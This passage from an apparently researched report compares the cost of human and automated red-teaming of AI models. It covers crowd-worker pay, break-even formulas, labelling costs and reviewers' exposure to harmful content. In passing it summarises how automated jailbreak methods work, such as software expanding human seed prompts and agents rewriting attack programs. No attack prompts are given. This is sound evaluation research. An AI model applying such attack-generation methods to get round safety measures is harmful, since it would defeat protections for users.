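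Harms that affect particular users may be hard for either kind of attacker to find. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, including in-house testers, contractors and university researchers. The problems they report include subtle risks to vulnerable users that remain invisible until after release, and a lack of testing methods built around users. Neither a program that makes thousands of attempts at a fixed list of goals nor a contest with the same list would solve these problems.

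### Expanding human ideas with software

Many developers test with both people and software. OpenAI uses manual, automated and mixed methods, and brings in outside experts for both manual and automated testing, according to its paper *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. The usual argument for combining the two is that people supply ideas and software tries many variations.

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Scale Gap*, tested a method of this kind, called Seed2Harvest, on text-to-image systems. They focused on prompts that look harmless but lead to unsafe or biased images. They analysed 3,748 prompts that people wrote to provoke such failures and identified the strategies behind them. Software then used these strategies to expand human-written "seed" prompts into larger sets.

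On three datasets, the expanded prompts were about as effective as the human ones and had about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage on average. The method could help a small team check whether a failure involving one country or group also occurs with others. A crowd worker would need a long time to write all those versions and might not know enough about each place.

Attacks that cover more places and groups do not necessarily reveal more kinds of failure, as the reused templates in Anthropic's campaign showed. Changing only the place or group in an attack is most informative when the system treats the groups differently, for example by refusing to stereotype one nationality but not another. If the system fails in the same way for every group, the attacks all reveal the same problem.

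Expansion may also preserve the gaps in the original prompts. If none of the seed writers thought of a certain harm, software that imitates their strategies is unlikely to find it. A developer might therefore get more from 20 seeds by people with different backgrounds and knowledge than from 200 by one attacker.

People can also guide an automated attacker as it works. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responded well to examples and to general advice about strategy, which would let a specialist direct it towards a suspected weakness without writing each attack.

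On Crucible, users who combined automation with manual work solved 63.1% of their puzzles, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. These figures don't show that adding a person makes an automated attack worse, because users again chose their own approach. Some probably switched methods because they were stuck, which would make the mixed cases harder on average.

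## What human and automated testing cost

Researchers often justify automated attacks by citing the expense of human ones. Mehrabi and colleagues called human attacks "costly and not scalable" in 2022, and OpenAI made a similar case when it introduced GPT-Red in 2026. Anthropic described manual testing as expensive at scale in a report on its own crowdsourced campaign.

A human testing campaign can be cheap per attack but too slow to repeat for every new model, so cost and scale are separate complaints. OpenAI's complaint is mostly about scale. It says human exercises take a long time to design and run, and can't supply enough varied attacks to train a model on. Published prices are better evidence of whether human testing is too expensive.

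### Pay for 38,961 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The table's figures come from applying these rates to the whole campaign and from the workers' own reports that about 35% of attacks succeeded.

| | At $7.50 per set | At $9.50 per set |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per attack | $1.50 | $1.90 |
| Pay for all 38,961 attacks | about $58,000 | about $74,000 |
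| Pay per reported success | about $4.30 | about $5.40 |

The team's own figure for the crowd workers, "at least $60K", fits this range. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, Amazon also charged a 20% fee on top of workers' pay, and another 20% for tasks that ten or more people completed. The first 20% alone would raise the total to between $70,000 and $89,000.

The 17 workers from Upwork earned $20 an hour instead of a fixed price per set, and the reviewers earned at least that much. If each reading of a transcript took three minutes, having three people review 1,000 transcripts would have cost about $3,000. Requesters don't pay for work they reject, but their staff have to check it and find someone to redo it. Accepted attacks that reuse a template cost as much as original ones.

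Ganguli and colleagues estimate that including engineering time and the cost of training and running the models would make the total at least ten times what the crowd workers cost. The total would then be at least $600,000, or about $15 per attack and $44 per reported success. Crowd workers' pay was at most about a tenth of that, so using software to write the attacks would have saved no more than a tenth, and the software would have needed engineers too.

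The campaign also needed a reasonable amount of labour. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so all the attacks took at most about 3,900 hours, or 12 hours per worker on average. The 50 or so people who wrote most of them would have needed about 62 hours each. A team could finish sooner by recruiting more people.

Human testing is hard to scale to a million attacks, or to a new set every few weeks, because pay rises in proportion to the number of attacks. At Anthropic's lower rate, a million attacks would cost $1.5 million before fees.

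### The price of a label

Mehrabi and colleagues automated the writing but paid people to judge the results. They report paying 0.30 per task but don't state the currency or how many conversations a task contained. If the payment was in dollars and each task was one worker's rating of one conversation, the 900 ratings of attacks cost $270 and the 243 ratings of defences cost about $73, before fees. If each task contained ten conversations, the total was about $34.

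On the first assumption, the three ratings of a conversation cost $0.90, about half of what Anthropic paid a person to write one. A hundred attacks written by people would have cost $150 to $190 at Anthropic's rates, less than the team spent on rating its automated attacks. Saving money on human attackers was therefore not much of a reason to automate a study of this size.

Under the same assumption, the wage was modest. A worker would have had to read a ten-turn conversation and answer four questions in 90 seconds to earn the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends.

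Short texts are cheaper to label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six Prolific workers label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. This cost $416, or $0.083 per comment, compared with about $0.001 per comment for the language model GPT-5.2. Some comments had three or six raters, so each judgment cost less, about $0.05. In the main round, the workers' pay covered less than ten seconds per judgment, which may be enough for a comment of about 14 words but not for a conversation.

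Three of four classifiers performed better when trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, than when trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. However, the human majority confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people are still needed to evaluate the results, even if software can supply the training labels. Red-teaming would therefore still need some human labels, because its labels determine the attack success rate.

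Platform fees add a lot to the price of human work. Prolific usually charges companies 42.8% on top of participants' pay, and academic and non-profit customers 33.3%. A company that pays workers $12 an hour therefore spends about $17 an hour. At Prolific's company rate, Anthropic's attackers would have cost $83,000 to $106,000.

### The price of an automated attack

*AMT-X* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.067 per automated attack, which can run to several turns. This includes $0.020 for the attacking model and $0.046 for the models under attack. Anthropic's workers cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison favors the automated attacks, because the $0.067 comes from a single run of about 42 attacks and the breakdown lists no cost for judging.

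The choice of model can make a much larger difference. *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence rather than attacks, used the same procedure for every model, and its five-turn conversations cost from $0.04 to $1.62 each. The highest price is about what Anthropic paid a person. Each conversation involved about 26 calls to the model, more than a simple attack would need.

Judging the results of an automated attack can cost more than running it. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), the automated judge accounted for about $400 of the $600 spent on calls to commercial models, because it assessed every reply. It gave more than 72,000 verdicts, at about half a cent each. Developing the method cost another $150.

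By contrast, judging accounted for only 2% to 5% of the cost in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), which tests whether chatbots give in to a persistent user. A cheap model judged each conversation once, while an expensive one played the user for five turns. Testing each chatbot took 228 conversations and cost $20 to $46, or about $0.09 to $0.20 per conversation. A developer can therefore save money by judging whole conversations instead of single replies, but loses information about when an attack succeeded.

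These prices all cover running software that already exists. Developing it can be expensive. OpenAI gives no price for GPT-Red, but says it trained the system with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training. The company can spread this cost over many uses because it has used GPT-Red or an earlier version in training every production model since GPT-5.3. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so smaller developers can't benefit from the low price of each additional attack.

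### When automation becomes cheaper

A simple model shows how these prices fit together. If people write n attacks at a cost of w each, and k annotators label every attack at a cost of r per label, human testing costs:

n(w + kr)

Automated testing has a fixed cost F for building or adapting the software. Each attack then costs g to generate and j to judge automatically, and people check m of the results:

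F + n(g + j) + mkr

The two methods cost the same when:

n = (F + mkr) / (w + kr − g − j)

The numerator is the developer's upfront cost of automation, and the denominator is the saving on each attack. If the denominator is zero or negative, automation never becomes cheaper.

The inputs below are illustrative. The value of w is Anthropic's lower rate plus a fee of one third, and r is the $0.30 that Mehrabi and colleagues may have paid per rating, plus the same fractional fee. The value of g is close to *AMT-X*'s figure, and the other inputs are assumptions.

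| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Writing an attack by hand (w) | $2.00 |
| Annotators per attack (k) | 3 |
| One human label (r) | $0.40 |
| Fixed cost of automation (F) | $5,000 |
| Generating an attack (g) | $0.07 |
| Judging it automatically (j) | $0.13 |
| Results that people check (m) | 500 |

A human attack with its three labels costs $3.20 and an automated one costs $0.20, but automated testing also has fixed costs of $5,600, including $600 for the human checks. The two methods therefore cost the same at about 1,867 attacks ($5,600 / $3.00). For 1,000 attacks, people would cost $3,200 and software $5,800. For 10,000, people would cost $32,000 and software $7,600.

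The break-even point depends mostly on the fixed cost, F. It would be about 16,900 attacks if F were $50,000 and about 167,000 if F were $500,000. A developer who can use a free tool with little adaptation may save money after a few hundred attacks. A company that trains its own attacking model needs very many attacks, or some other benefit such as better training data, to justify the expense.

The model is biased against software in one respect, because it omits the fixed costs of human campaigns, which include building the interface, writing the instructions and managing the workers. If these costs equal F, the fixed costs cancel out, and software is cheaper from the first attack as long as generating and judging an attack costs less than paying someone to write one. This holds even if people label every result.

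Two other assumptions favour software. The model holds m at 500 regardless of the number of attacks, which is reasonable if one check of the judge is valid for the whole campaign. But a judge can be accurate on one chatbot's replies and poor on another's, so a developer who tests ten chatbots may need ten sets of human labels. The model also treats an automated attack as a perfect substitute for a human one.

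People still decide what automated tests look for, because they write the software's instructions. Feffer and colleagues describe rewording those instructions as a way to change what a test finds with little or no extra computing. The person rewording them needs to understand the harm being tested for, and that person's time should be counted in F.

### Attempts, successes and distinct failures

The method with the lowest cost per attempt may not have the lowest cost per problem found. In the illustrative table below, one program tries many different attacks that seldom work, and another repeats a single attack that works half the time.

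| | People | Varied program | Repetitive program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $3,200 | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Successes | 320 | 200 | 2,500 |
| Distinct failures | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Cost per attempt | $3.20 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Cost per success | $10 | $20 | $1 |
| Cost per distinct failure | $40 | $80 | $250 |

A developer who needs many training examples might choose the repetitive program, which costs less per successful attack, but one who wants to know what is wrong with a chatbot would do better with human testers, who cost less per distinct failure. Counting distinct failures requires a rule for when two successful attacks reveal the same weakness, and a looser or stricter rule could change which method is cheaper.

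Nasr and colleagues warn against using the number of attempts to compare people with software. A program often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, but it may still need less time or find more weaknesses. The average success rate of human attackers can also mislead, because beginners and people who keep submitting the same attack lower it.

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate several of these costs for one automated method. A coding agent repeatedly rewrites an attack program and keeps the changes that improve the program's score. A run against four easier targets produced 579 successes for $41.07, or $0.07 each. A run against two harder targets produced 258 for $74.78, or $0.29 each. Judging took 54% to 72% of the spending because three models assessed every reply.

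The difference between the runs is a reason not to compare these figures with Anthropic's $4.30 to $5.40 per success, since Anthropic's workers attacked models from 2022. Human testing would also cost more per success against a stronger model. In the 2025 competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, attacks costing $1.50 each would cost $300 per success.

The $0.07 would also be higher if it were calculated per distinct failure. The cheaper run found successful attacks in all eight of its harm categories within the first $5, but 90% of its successes used three techniques that the researchers had supplied. In the harder run, two techniques that the agent developed itself accounted for 97% of the successes. The team arguably paid about $75 for two useful discoveries and many variations on them.

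The cost is even higher if only repeatable successes count. When Gautam and colleagues re-sent prompts from the harder run, only about 29% worked again on one target and 43% on the other. If those rates held for all 258 successes, each repeatable success cost about $0.67 to $1.00. An attack that works only sometimes still matters to developers, because an attacker can keep trying.

The cost per success also rises when the judge wrongly calls replies harmful. Human labels confirmed 91% of the replies that the AutoRISE judges called harmful, which would raise the cheaper run's cost per success from $0.071 to about $0.078. In the study of judges on attacked chatbots, people agreed with only 22% of one judge's verdicts that a reply was harmful. At that rate, the cheaper run's cost per success would be $0.32.

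Gautam and colleagues paid for no human labels, but they checked their judges against 1,100 replies from existing datasets that someone else had paid to label. Developers who test for a new kind of harm, or in a language without such datasets, would have to pay for their own labels.

Cost estimates must also include failed attempts. *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests language models on red-teaming challenges without human help, reports that successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06 and failed ones between $0.096 and $133.35. Failed runs tend to cost more partly because a run can stop as soon as it succeeds, while a failing one continues. The cost per success is the average cost of all runs divided by the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate but averaged $6.70 per run, compared with $0.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude would have to succeed more than 50 times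 as often as Gemini to be cheaper per success, although it may still be worth the money if it solves challenges that Gemini cannot.

### Low pay and unpaid time

When developers pay little for testing, it can be at the workers' expense. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that their Mechanical Turk workers earned at least California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour, because they could finish two sets an hour. The estimate leaves out the time workers spend looking for their next task.

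Waiting for tasks is a large part of data work, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union and TechEquity. It surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time.

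A worker with the median wage and hours who also works three unpaid hours a week effectively earns about $13.60 an hour. With eight unpaid hours, that falls to about $11.80. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

The survey is small, comes from organisations that campaign on these issues, and covers many kinds of data work besides red-teaming, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Some of its findings also bear on label quality. Regularly receiving tasks without adequate training was a problem for 87% of the workers, and more than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. A developer who saves money by cutting the time per label may get less reliable labels.

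Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes depending on the platform for a full-time income. She began in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home. Amazon and its supporters have argued that Mechanical Turk was never meant to be a full-time job, and others have said that workers chose to accept low pay. Kauffman replies that she had no meaningful choice, and that many other workers were carers, single parents or people with disabilities who had trouble finding ordinary jobs.

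Crowd workers depend on requesters' approval, so they may be reluctant to complain about pay. Mehrabi and colleagues invited comments on their task and received none objecting to the pay, but this is weak evidence that the pay was fair.

Workers lost even this income when Mechanical Turk closed. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) promised payment for completed and approved work. Developers could also no longer reach the platform's workers through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI.

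Prize competitions pay even less predictably. The $40,000 in prizes in the 2025 competition averages $86 for each of its 464 contestants, over three weeks. Fifty people accounted for most of the activity, so many of the others probably earned little or nothing. Competitions are cheap for organisers partly because they don't pay for most of the time contestants spend.

### Exposure to disturbing material

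Ganguli and colleagues considered reviewing riskier than attacking, because attackers can choose what they write about while reviewers have to read what others have written. They took advice from professionals with experience protecting people from harmful content. They gave both groups specific warnings, told attackers to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and encouraged breaks and other tasks in between. Reviewers also had the shared Slack channel and could skip a transcript.

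The professionals also advised paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material. The team followed this advice for reviewers but paid most attackers per set of conversations, which Mechanical Turk's fixed-price system encouraged. These attackers therefore had a financial reason to skip the breaks the team recommended.

Reviewers could complete a survey about how the work made them feel, with ratings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Fifteen people gave 49 responses in total.

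| Feeling | Average | Feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 | Upset | 0.31 |
| Active | 1.33 | Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Alert | 1.02 | Nervous | 0.24 |
| Determined | 0.98 | Afraid | 0.24 |
| Inspired | 0.92 | Hostile | 0.16 |

These results are encouraging, and several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional and the team sent it out irregularly, so people who disliked the work may have left or not replied. An average can also hide a few bad experiences. The 0.31 for "upset" could come from 15 responses of 1, or from three responses of 4 and one of 3. The survey covered tasks reviewers had just finished, so it can't show whether the material troubled them later.

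Reducing such exposure is one of the better arguments for automation, and Hakimi and colleagues give it as a reason for their work. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, a workshop proposal by Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), describes a tension between testing more and protecting the people who do it. It suggests tools to support human testers, such as libraries of scenarios and ways to align automated tests with expert judgment.

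Automation can also concentrate the exposure on fewer people. Suppose people write 1,000 attacks, 35% succeed, and three reviewers read each transcript. The reviewers do 3,000 readings, and 1,050 of those are of successful attacks. Now suppose software writes 10,000 attacks, a judge marks some as successful, and three people each check the same 500 of those. If the judge is right about 91% of the 500, the three people do only 1,500 readings, but 1,365 of those are of successful attacks.

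The human attackers in the first campaign would also have seen their own 350 successes, so the total exposure is about the same. In the automated campaign, the reviewers get all of it, and almost everything they read is harmful. A random sample of 500 results would usually contain more harmless conversations. It would also let the reviewers find harmful replies that the judge had missed, which they can't do if they read only the ones it flagged.
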